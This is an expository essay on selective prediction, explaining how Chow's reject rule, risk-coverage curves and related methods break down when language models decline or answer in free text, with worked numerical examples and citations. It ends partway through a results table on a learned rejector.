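# Why reject-option theory transfers poorly to open-ended language generation

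## The reject option in classification and what it assumes

A reject option lets a predictive system decline to make a prediction. The idea goes back to the character-reading machines of the 1950s, which could set a doubtful character aside instead of guessing. It is now a standard tool in machine learning, where it is usually called abstention, and its theory gives exact conditions under which declining is better than guessing. Developers would also like language models, the programs behind chat assistants, to decline when they should. But the theory transfers poorly to these models, which answer in free text.

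A classifier asked what causes scurvy also receives a list of labels, say lack of vitamin C, lack of vitamin D, and infection. It assigns each a probability, perhaps 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and outputs the most probable label if its probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. Anyone with the answer key can mark the result. A language model receives the question with no list. It may write "a lack of vitamin C", or "vitamin C deficiency, usually after months without fresh food", or "poor diet", or "probably some vitamin deficiency, though I'm not certain". The first two amount to the same answer. "Poor diet" is true but perhaps too vague to count. The last is part answer and part refusal, and it is not obvious how to score it.

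### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

The definitions in general use follow *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). A selective predictor consists of a predictor, which produces an output for every input, and a selection rule, which decides for each input whether to return that output. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs. If an error has a loss of one and a correct answer a loss of zero, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

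In practice, the selection rule is nearly always a threshold on a confidence score, which is any number that ranks outputs from least to most likely to be correct. Neural classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of these is the usual confidence score. This score remains the baseline in current work such as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), where the least confident cases are deferred.

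Moving the threshold trades coverage against risk. Suppose a system has answered ten questions, ranked here from most to least confident, and that the fourth, eighth and tenth answers are wrong. Releasing only the top answer, then the top two, and so on gives the figures below, where coverage is the number of answers released divided by ten:

| Answers released | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
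|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The risk-coverage curve plots this risk against coverage. Risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 0.3, rises to 0.25 when the fourth answer is included, and falls to 0.14 after three more correct answers. The eighth answer is wrong and raises it to 0.25 again. At full coverage, risk is 0.30, the error rate of a system that never abstains.

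The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages, which is 0.153 here. If the system rejected answers in random order, its expected risk would be 0.30, the overall error rate, at every coverage, so its expected AURC would also be 0.30. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses random rejection as its baseline. If the three errors were ranked last, AURC would fall to 0.065, the lowest value any ordering of these ten answers could give.

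The gap between the actual and the best possible value, 0.088 here, is called excess AURC. It was meant to isolate the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the predictor, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points to several works showing that it still varies with overall accuracy. The paper also objects to averaging selective risk over thresholds at all. Among the ten answers, for example, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the total 0.153 and the one in tenth place contributes 0.010, so this confident mistake weighs eleven times as much as the unconfident one. Some users would want that, but comparing AURC between two systems with different error rates reveals little about which one is better at ranking its correct answers above its errors.

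The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every confidence value would leave all ten columns of the table unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that calibration methods that stretch or compress scores without reordering them do little to close the gap to a perfect ranking.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), writing about character recognition, treated the choice of where on the curve to operate as a statistical decision problem. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. His 1970 paper worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule can be derived in a few lines.

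Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c. For an input x, let p(y|x) be the posterior, the probability that y is the true label given that input. A system that outputs y is wrong with probability 1 − p(y|x), and that is also the expected cost of the output. The cheapest label to output is therefore the one with the largest posterior. Rejecting costs c whatever the true label turns out to be. So the system should predict when

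1 − max p(y|x) ≤ c, which is the same as max p(y|x) ≥ 1 − c,

and reject otherwise. The total cost is an average over inputs, and the choice at one input does not constrain the choice at another, so a rule that is cheapest at every input is cheapest overall. When the two sides are equal, both actions cost the same and the convention is free; Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, reject in that case.

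In the scurvy example, the posteriors are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so answering "lack of vitamin C" has an expected loss of 0.3. If rejection has a loss of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 and the system should decline, since 0.2 is less than 0.3. With the same posteriors and a rejection loss of 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.6 and the system should answer.

When the underlying probabilities are fully known, every answer that passes the threshold has at most a probability c of being wrong, so the rejection cost c also caps the error rate among answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener credit this observation to Chow's 1970 paper. With three labels, the largest posterior can never fall below one third, so a rejection cost above two thirds would mean never rejecting. This minimum posterior falls as the number of labels grows.

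Chow's rule does not require the full posterior. With c = 0.2, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, it is enough to know whether the top probability exceeds 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They use this to build a rejector from one yes-or-no classifier per label, each trained with unequal costs for its two kinds of error so that it should output yes only when its label's probability is above the threshold. If no classifier outputs yes, the system rejects. The rule does need correctly scaled probabilities, because a score of 0.8 for a true probability of 0.6 puts the threshold in the wrong place. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite work arguing that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the posteriors contain estimation errors.

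There is a way round the scale problem, using graded examples. In terms of the curve, the average cost per question is

c × (1 − coverage) + selective risk × coverage.

For the ten answers above and c = 0.2, the minimum is 0.14, reached by releasing the top three. With c = 0.4, it is 0.22, reached by releasing the top seven. This calculation needs a ranking, a cost, and a verdict of right or wrong on each answer, but no posterior. That makes it the more promising route for language models, though ten graded answers would be far too few to trust the threshold on new questions.

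### From a known cost to a target error rate

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach from a finite sample. They worked with noise-free, two-label problems and paid special attention to the case where no errors are allowed. Their strategy for that case answers only where all the candidate classifiers that fit the training data agree. This guarantees some coverage with a finite set of candidates once the sample is large enough, but with an infinite set the learner may, in the worst case, have to reject everything. They also noted that people often cannot put a number on the penalty for rejection, and described two alternatives, capping the error rate and rejecting as little as possible, or fixing the coverage and minimising the error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the capped-error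 version to deep networks. Their example was a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where a sensible rejection penalty is hard to set. Given a trained network and a target error rate, their method searches for a threshold that meets the target with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

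Early work that applied the reject option to language kept a finite list of labels. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied systems that answer a question by selecting a stretch of words from a given passage. The candidates change with the passage, but there are finitely many, the model gives each a probability, and grading is by exact match. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, thresholding the top probability let the system answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. A separately trained predictor of errors raised that to 56%, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed about 75%. Ranking was clearly the weak point, and the framework could measure it because every term in it had a definite value. Some recent work also keeps the label list. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction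 in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention in three current language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. Given the question and the text produced so far, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The surrounding software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the string probability, which is the probability of that exact sequence of words, not the probability that the answer is correct. Each step resembles classification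 with a fixed label set, except that there is seldom a single right next token. For example, after "Scurvy comes from", the words "a", "too", "not" and "vitamin" can all lead to a correct sentence. Only the finished text can be correct or incorrect, and the model never chooses among finished texts in one step. The procedure also has no separate option for declining, so the model produces "I don't know" token by token, like any answer.

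### Five assumptions

Chow's rule and the methods built on it depend on five conditions that are so natural in classification that papers usually state them only in the notation.

1. The set of labels is fixed before the system predicts. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, begin with an observation that comes from one of m possible classes, and the later papers number their labels in the same way. For a free-text answer nobody can write out the list in advance, and a great many of its entries would be the same answer in different words.

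2. Comparing labels settles the loss. If the predicted label equals the true one the loss is zero, and otherwise it is one. No comparison of this kind decides whether "poor diet" is a correct answer about scurvy; a person or a program has to judge, and judges can disagree or make mistakes.

3. Each input has a posterior over the labels, and the system can estimate it, or can at least tell whether its largest value clears the threshold. A language model does output probabilities, but they attach to tokens and strings. Several strings may share the probability of one correct answer.

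4. Rejection is a separate action with a known cost. Scoring rules for character recognition made the separation physical: NIST, the American standards institute, accepted rejection files alongside the labels, with a 0 or 1 for each image, where 1 meant that the image should count as a reject and as neither right nor wrong. A language model declines in words, sometimes halfway, and someone has to decide afterwards whether it declined. The cost may also differ from one user to the next.

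5. There is one decision per input: the prediction goes out or it does not. A paragraph on scurvy might give the cause correctly, the usual dose of vitamin C wrongly and the history of the disease doubtfully, and a single yes or no on the whole paragraph either releases the wrong dose or withholds the correct cause.

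## Why the probability of a text is not the probability that it is correct

Chow's rule is derived from the claim that a system that outputs the label y is wrong with probability 1 − p(y|x). This is true in classification because exactly one label on the list is right. For example, the labels "the cause is lack of vitamin C" and "the cause is infection" exclude each other. The posteriors therefore sum to one, and an accurate model's top posterior is the probability that its top label is correct.

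A language model's probabilities also sum to one. The string probability q(s|x) is the probability that the model writes the text s in reply to the question x. These probabilities sum to one because the model writes one text per attempt, even when several texts would be correct. The probabilities that each text is correct need not sum to any particular value. If three answers are equally good, each can have probability one of being correct, and if the question rests on a false premise, every direct answer has probability zero. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that an image in class 17 is not also in class 29, whereas a sentence usually means the same thing as many other sentences.

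A developer who puts q(s|x) into Chow's rule in place of p(y|x) still gets a decision for every question. Four small cases show how bad these decisions can be. In each, a rejection has a loss of 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8.

### Four cases

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.3 each, and something wrong with probability 0.1. No text reaches the 0.8 threshold, so the rule abstains. But an answer sampled from this model is correct with probability 0.9, so answering has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss from abstaining.

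Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named and demonstrated the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. When the language model GPT-3 had to choose the most populous nation in North America from two options, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the experimenters rewrote "USA" as "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability, because the new spelling is rare.

According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition between strings with the same meaning cannot change which answer option wins if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. This condition is not enough for abstention, which depends on whether the answer's probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and all other strings share the remaining 0.2. The gap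 is 0.4, so the winner cannot change. But the total probability of its meaning could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how much of the remaining 0.2 is on synonyms, so we cannot tell whether it exceeds a threshold of 0.7.

Kuhn and colleagues deal with the Paris problem by adding up the probabilities of texts that mean the same thing. They treat two texts as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" can match a full sentence. In their example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" has 0.4 and "London" has 0.1. Merging the first two gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, from 0.94 to 0.33. They call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy, and it is the right fix for questions like this one.

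Merging answers by meaning does not help with the request "name a prime number below 12", because the five correct answers, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, all mean different things. A model that gives each of them a probability of 0.2 has an entropy of 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five outcomes, yet it is always right. Now suppose the question is how many players a cricket team has, with the hint that the number is a prime below 12. A model without the relevant information might spread its probability evenly over the same five numbers, and it would be wrong four times in five. The two distributions are identical, so any score computed from the distribution alone must give both questions the same confidence, even though the first accepts five answers and the second accepts only one.

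Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this with 539 questions, each written in one version with a single correct answer and another that accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They ran 16 confidence scores on five models and measured how well each score ordered the answers, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect ordering. All 16 scores did worse on the questions with several correct answers. String probability fell from 0.580 to 0.417, and semantic entropy from 0.589 to 0.429. Accuracy was similar on the two versions, so harder questions probably do not explain the fall. They attribute it to dilution. When N answers are equally good, each gets a probability of 1/N, which lowers the score as if the model lacked knowledge. *MAQA* (2024) also shows this dilution. The highest probability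 of any correct answer dropped as the number of correct answers grew, while the combined probability of the top five stayed about the same.

The opposite error, in which a model gives a wrong answer high probability, is more dangerous. Suppose that a model, asked for the hottest planet, writes "Mercury" with probability 0.95. The correct answer is Venus. Under the rule, the expected loss is only 0.05, so the answer is released, but the actual loss is 1. Sampling more answers does not expose the error, since nearly all of them are "Mercury". In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined questions where every sampled answer had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. The study covered two fairly small models, and the share may be lower in larger ones. Even so, agreement among samples from one model is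 evidence about what that model will write next time, and only indirect evidence that the answer is correct.

Length lowers the probability of a text even when nothing is wrong with its content. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer has a string probability of 0.86 and a twenty-token answer has 0.36. The rule releases "vitamin C deficiency" and withholds a full sentence with the same content. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama 3.1 8B translated text, string probability fell steadily as translations got longer, while three automatic measures of translation quality barely changed.

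The usual correction is to take the geometric mean over tokens, which gives 0.95 for both answers about scurvy. In the translation tests, such per-token scores had the opposite bias and made longer outputs look more certain. The corrected score is also no longer a probability, according to *MARS* (2024). Four equally likely two-token answers with string probabilities of 0.25 each have corrected scores of 0.5 each, which sum to two. Worse, the mean can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the other, a date, has 0.3, the string probability is 0.25, close to the date's 0.3, but the corrected score is 0.93.

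Length is sometimes relevant to correctness. Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems falls as solutions get longer, presumably because harder problems need more steps. Their method subtracts the length trend from the score and, for tasks like this, adds back the part that reflects real quality. They need graded examples to estimate that part.

| Question | Highest string probability | Decision at a threshold of 0.8 | Chance that a drawn answer is correct | Cheaper decision |
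|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.3 | abstain | 0.9 | answer |
| A prime below 12 | 0.2 | abstain | 1 | answer |
| Hottest planet | 0.95 | answer | 0.05 at most | abstain |
| Cause of scurvy, in 3 or 20 tokens | 0.86 or 0.36 | answer or abstain | the same for both | the same for both |

Changing the threshold does not fix the rule, because any threshold low enough to release a prime at 0.2 also releases "Mercury" at 0.95. Rescaling the scores does not help either if it keeps their order, because the incorrect answer still scores higher than the correct one.

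In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared string probability with correctness on six benchmarks, using models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct, most clearly in mathematics. Among several answers to the same question, the relationship was weak and inconsistent. On an instruction-following benchmark, it was often strongly negative for pretrained models with no further training. They report a near-perfect correlation on one mathematics set, but they calculated it from averages over ten groups of answers, which hides most of the scatter. Abstention depends on comparing different questions, where they did find a relationship, so string probability can be a serviceable way to rank answers across questions of one kind. But a threshold tuned on mathematics would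 mean little for instruction following.

### What a perfectly trained model would output

Chow's rule also fails for classifiers when they are confidently wrong. But if training succeeds, a classifier reproduces the distribution of its correctly labelled data, so it outputs the probability that each label is correct. A language model is trained towards other targets, and Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that none of these is the probability of being correct.

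In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A perfect imitator would give each continuation the probability with which people write it. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend also use a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 10% believed the Earth is flat. A model that matched those opinions would assert a flat Earth in about one conversation out of ten, a rate that reflects how common the belief is.

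Later stages of training reward good answers, which changes the ideal string probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model has to predict the next toss. The most accurate policy is to write "heads" every time, so the ideal probability of the string "heads" is 1, although its chance of being correct is 0.6. Many studies report that models trained in this way are overconfident. Wagner and Abend regard this finding as a category error, because accurate prediction requires the model to put its probability on its best guess.

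This argument is about ideal objectives. In practice, as they note, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so real systems end up somewhere between the two ideals. The probability of a string still need not match the probability that it is correct. For the coin, a value between how often people write "heads" and 1 could happen to be 0.6, but nothing in the training pushes it there.

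### Correctness as a yes-or-no event

Chow's argument works again once it concerns the right event. For each question x, define the acceptable set A(x), all the texts that would count as a correct answer. Releasing a text s costs 0 if s is in A(x) and 1 if it is not. Let r(x, s) be the probability that s is in A(x), given everything the system has to go on. Releasing s then has an expected loss of 1 − r(x, s), abstaining costs c, and the system should release the text when

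r(x, s) ≥ 1 − c.

The argument now requires only that no answer be both in the set and outside it, which is always true, so different answers no longer need to exclude each other. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives a more general version, in which the system abstains when the smallest expected loss among its possible answers reaches the loss from abstaining. With a right-or-wrong loss, this rule reduces to Chow's threshold.

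A particular answer to a particular question is either correct or not, so r is best read as a frequency. If r is 0.8, then 80% of the question-and-answer pairs that look the same to the system are correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, defines confidence as essentially this quantity and distinguishes it from the string probability. The distinction matters a good deal for models that write out their reasoning first, because a model can assign its final answer a probability near 1 given the faulty reasoning that precedes it.

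The 0.9 in the Paris case is the model's total probability on the acceptable set, which equals the average of r over the answers the model might write. A good estimate of r for each text is more useful than the average because it lets the system release an answer of "Paris" and hold back an answer of "London".

Chow's rule picks the best label and then decides whether to output it. With free text, the repaired rule recovers only the second step, because the system judges whatever the model has written, or the best of a few attempts. If the model writes "Mercury", a good estimate of r lets the system withhold that answer, but it does not produce "Venus". The repaired rule gives the decision with the lowest expected loss for the text at hand, but a better text may exist that the model never wrote.

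### What the repair costs

A classifier produces its posterior in the course of making a prediction. A language model's ordinary output includes no estimate of r, so developers have to get one elsewhere, usually by collecting verdicts on generated answers. In the formal setting of *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the verdict is an extra label that a person supplies after comparing the generated answer with a reference answer. Developers can grade any number of classifiers with one answer key, but a new language model writes new texts that the old verdicts do not cover.

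Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model itself to state the probability, since a stated probability can be about the event rather than its wording. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but cite evidence that they do better than scores from token probabilities. Goloburda and colleagues' results on matched questions are less encouraging. Stated confidence was among the best of the 16 scores when each question had one correct answer, at 0.611, but dropped to 0.262 when several answers were valid, the largest fall of any score. It held up for GPT-4.1 but fell sharply for Llama-3.3-70B. This fits Wagner and Abend's view that the weakness is in current models rather than the approach, but developers still have to work with the models they have.

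The value of r also depends on which answers count as acceptable. Suppose the reference answer is "scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C". An exact-match test accepts only that string. A two-way entailment test, the kind Kuhn and colleagues use to group samples, accepts paraphrases but rejects "a lack of vitamin C, usually after months without fresh food", because the added detail does not follow from the reference. Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if the reference follows from it. Their test accepts the added detail, but it would also accept an answer that gave the right cause along with a false date for the discovery of vitamin C.

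Suppose that 100 answers all have the same confidence score, and that 50 pass the exact-match test, 70 the two-way test and 85 the one-way test. Then r is 0.50, 0.70 or 0.85, depending on the test. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system withholds all 100 answers under either of the stricter tests and releases all of them under the loosest, even though the texts, the model and the score are the same. Lee and colleagues found that exact match made their selection rule far too conservative. None of the three tests is the true one, though, and a quiz host and a pharmacist could reasonably disagree about which to use.

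### Alternatives that nobody can list

A softmax classifier computes the posterior probability of each label by dividing that label's score by the total for all labels. The same calculation for free text would need a total over every acceptable text and every competing one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of exactly twenty tokens, and there is no limit on length.

A language model's probabilities over all texts sum to one if the model is certain to stop writing eventually, and Wagner and Abend note that common language models meet the conditions for this. Kuhn and colleagues are therefore not strictly correct when they write that language models lack a normalised probability density over sentences. However, nobody can compute the total probability of the acceptable texts, because that would require judging every text.

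In practice, developers sample a few answers and normalise over those, so the result depends on the sample. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. Entropy is even harder to estimate, because improbable texts contribute heavily to the average and a small sample contains few of them.

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers guaranteed to include the correct one at a chosen rate, has the same problem. Lee and colleagues note that these sets are often uninformative when the space of possible answers is unbounded. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the usual conformal scores intractable for open-ended generation and use a confidence score for a single answer to decide whether to abstain.

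### Whether rejection needs the full posterior

A good reply to much of this is that Chow's rule needs only the top label and whether its probability is above the threshold, not the whole posterior. Charoenphakdee and colleagues built their rejector on this point, citing Vladimir Vapnik's principle that when information is limited, one should not solve a more general problem first. Applied to text, the principle makes the 10^94 alternatives irrelevant, because the system has one answer and only has to determine whether r is above 0.8.

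Their method trains one classifier per label, which is impossible when the labels are all possible texts, but a single classifier that takes the question and the answer together as input can do the same job. With a rejection cost of 0.2, training should assign a loss of 0.8 to releasing a wrong answer and 0.2 to withholding a correct one. The classifier that minimizes the expected loss then outputs yes exactly when r is above 0.8. In their setting, where the rejection cost is less than half the cost of an error, at most one label can pass, whereas any number of texts can pass here. This does no harm because any of the five primes is a correct answer.

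The reply removes the need to list the alternatives, normalise over them, or know r exactly. But the classifier still learns from verdicts that depend on someone's choice of acceptable set. The rejection cost is also built into the training, so a user with a different cost needs a new classifier, or a score reliable enough for a second threshold. The classifier needs evidence that bears on correctness. A system that uses string probability alone gets even the one required fact wrong, because it puts "Mercury" above the threshold and a correct prime below it. The classifier has to use the question as input, at least to distinguish a request for any prime from a request for a particular one.

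*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) tests a design of this kind, in which the answering model stays fixed and a separately trained selector decides whether to show its answer. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selector answered more questions on average than the calibrated filter it was compared with, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. The study also used NQ-Open, a collection built from real search queries, but it does not claim reliable abstention across datasets. This is unsurprising, because a classifier trained on verdicts about trivia has learned which trivia answers tend to be wrong, and Chow's rule gives no reason to expect the same signs of error in other questions.

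## Rejection when an answer can be partly right

Even when applied to an acceptable set, Chow's rule requires each text to be either right or wrong, but many answers are partly right. A language model asked for the four members of the Beatles may name three correctly and put their manager, Brian Epstein, in place of George Harrison. One grader would call that answer wrong, and another would call it three-quarters right. The reject option can work with either grade, but the two can lead to opposite decisions about whether to answer.

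### The reject rule for any loss

Let ℓ(y, s) be the loss from releasing the output s when the truth is y. For an input x, every possible output has an expected loss, which is the average of ℓ over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities. Let r*(x) be the smallest of these expected losses. If abstaining costs c, the system should abstain when

r*(x) > c

and otherwise release the output with the smallest expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states this rule for a finite set of labels and a known distribution. Chow's rule is the special case in which every loss is zero or one.

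Suppose that abstaining has a loss of 0.4. If the loss is the share of wrong names, the Beatles answer has a loss of 0.25, so the system should release it. If all four names must be right, the same answer has a loss of 1, so the system should abstain.

Before anyone grades the answer, the system has only probabilities. Suppose each of the four names is right with probability 0.75. The expected share of wrong names is 0.25 however the errors are related, but the chance that all four are right depends on that relation. If the errors are independent, that chance is 0.32, so the expected loss is 0.68 and the system should abstain. If the four names are always right or wrong together, the expected loss is 0.25 and the system should answer. A separate confidence score for each name cannot distinguish these two cases.

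The loss also affects what the system should write. If a missing name and a wrong name are penalized equally, a system unsure of the fourth Beatle can guess without increasing its loss. If a wrong name is penalized more, the system may do better to give three names and stop. Methods that split long answers into claims depend on a loss that penalizes wrong claims more than missing ones.

### Answers between guessing and abstaining

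Text also lets a system be less specific. Suppose someone asks when a minor painter was born, and the model's best year is right with probability 0.5, its decade with probability 0.8 and its century with probability 0.97. Let a correct year be worth 1, a correct decade 0.6 and a correct century 0.3, let any wrong answer be worth −1, and let abstaining be worth 0. The expected values are

- year: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0
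- decade: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28
- century: 0.97 × 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.26

A system that can only name a year or abstain has an expected value of 0 either way. Naming the decade is better than either. The general reject rule still applies, with values in place of losses. Subtracting each value from 1 and halving the result gives losses between 0 and 1. Abstaining then has a loss of 0.5, and the answers have expected losses of 0.5, 0.36 and 0.37.

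If a correct century is worth 0.4 instead of 0.3, its expected value rises to 0.36 and it becomes the best answer. A worth of 0.32 would be enough.

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) studies answers that can be partly right, using about 12,000 questions that each have correct answers at several levels of detail. For example, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England all count as correct for Fiona Lewis's birthplace. The method samples several answers from a model and then prompts a model to state what the samples have in common. Asked when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all in 1958, so the combined answer would be "1958", which is correct.

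With PaLM 2-M, a Google language model, half of the ordinary answers were wrong. The combining method and prompts that allowed "I don't know" both reduced this to between 35% and 37%. The combining method abstained on about 7% of questions and gave correct but less specific answers on about 20%, while the figures with a prompt were 20% and 5%. The combining method therefore replaced many abstentions with vaguer answers at a similar error rate. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of those answers may be lucky guesses, because a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person.

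### Where the values come from

An answer key that lists a painter's birth year as 1874 does not determine how much credit the answer "the 1870s" should get. That depends on who is asking, because someone searching parish registers may need the year, while a museum visitor may be happy with the century. Researchers who score such answers therefore have to decide the credit themselves.

Yona and colleagues give the most specific correct answer a value of 1 and multiply by e^(−λ) for each step down in detail, where λ is a free parameter. Errors and abstentions both score 0, so on this scale alone, abstaining can never beat a guess that has some chance of being right. For the painter, the century is best if λ is below 0.19, the decade is best up to 0.47, and the year is best above that. They also report accuracy among the questions answered, which penalises errors, but they don't specify how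 to weigh the two measures against each other.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, calculate the value of a correct date from the width of the interval it names:

value = log(1000 / width) / log(1000 / finest width),

with widths in years. An answer that only narrows the date to a thousand years is worth 0, and an exact day is worth 1. The formula gives a correct year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. An error scores −1 and an abstention 0. This is less arbitrary than choosing λ, but it still depends on the finest level of detail. If the day is the finest level, the painter's century is the best answer. If the year is, the decade is best.

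| Values assumed | Year | Decade | Century | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6 and 0.3, error −1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.26 | decade |
| 1, 0.6 and 0.4, error −1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.36 | century |
| 1, 0.6 and 0.3, error 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.29 | year |
| Interval formula, day finest, error −1 | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 | century |
| Interval formula, year finest, error −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | decade |

The formula also assumes that the person asking initially considers every day in the thousand years equally likely. But someone who already knows the painter was an Impressionist learns almost nothing from "the nineteenth century". Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that the uniform prior and the fixed penalty ignore such differences.

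Their experiments show that the choice of measure can determine which system looks better. They trained four models to answer at the finest level of detail on which at least 16 of 20 sampled answers agreed. On questions about where well-known people were born or died, training lowered the accuracy of Ministral 3 3B from 44% to 32% but raised its average value from −0.12 to 0.05. On questions about dates, keeping only the year from the untrained model's answers gave higher accuracy than training (75% against 70%) but half the average value (0.15 against 0.30).

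For questions with no natural interval, such as who wrote a book, Ellinger and Groh ranked answers without giving them numerical scores. A correct answer ranks above an abstention, an abstention ranks above an error, and the more specific of two correct answers ranks higher. Training raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B on these questions from 25% to 36%, but the untrained model's answer ranked higher in almost half of the comparisons and the trained model's in only 14%. Most of the trained model's losses came from questions where it gave a wrong answer and the untrained model abstained. A weakness of the ranking is that a generic answer such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or untrained. A ranking also cannot show how much extra risk of error a more useful answer justifies.

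### Learning to reject with a fixed predictor

The general rule also needs an estimate of the expected loss. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning a rejection rule for generated text from right-or-wrong verdicts. The task was to edit a sentence from a passage so that it can stand alone, such as changing "Taylor has worked for the Sara Lee Corporation" to "Goldie Taylor has worked for the Sara Lee Corporation". Each sentence has many acceptable edits, but the training data usually contain only one. Training the editing model and the rejector together would require a verdict on any edit the model might produce, so the researchers kept the model fixed and labelled 2,000 of its outputs by hand.

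Releasing an unacceptable edit costs 1 and withholding any edit costs c, so the best rejector follows Chow's rule for the acceptable set. The rejector outputs a number r and releases the edit when r is above zero. Minimising this loss directly is computationally intractable, so the researchers train on a smooth substitute:

exp(α(r − a)/2) + c × exp(−βr),

where a is 1 for an acceptable edit and −1 for an unacceptable one, and α and β are positive constants. The first term grows as r rises, and it is larger for unacceptable edits, so it penalises releasing them. The second grows as r falls and penalises withholding. Let η be the probability that the edit is acceptable. At r = 0, the first term pushes r down with a force of

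(α/2) × (η e^(−α/2) + (1 − η) e^(α/2)),

and the second pushes it up with a force of βc. Mohri and colleagues choose β so that the two forces are equal when η = 1 − c. The substitute then has its minimum above zero exactly when releasing is the better choice, and zero serves as the threshold with no further tuning.

They also prove that if a rejector's expected substitute loss is within ε of the minimum, its expected true loss is within a constant times √ε of the minimum. With α = 4, as in their main experiment, and c = 0.05, the constant is about 0.64. A system that withholds everything has a loss of 0.05, so it is already within 0.05 of the minimum, and the guarantee improves on that only when ε is below about 0.006. The guarantee does not establish how many labelled examples are needed to reach that ε, and it does not cap the error rate.

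Of the 2,000 edits in the experiment, 1,019 were acceptable, 220 were not, and 761 added information that appeared only in the page's title. The researchers counted the 761 as acceptable because they were probably true, which left an error rate of 11%. They trained on 1,500 examples and tested on 500, in four splits.

| Method | Share released | Errors among released edits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rejector, c = 0.07 | 90.6% | 5.5% |
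| Learned rejector, c = 0.05 | 88.1% | 5.1% |
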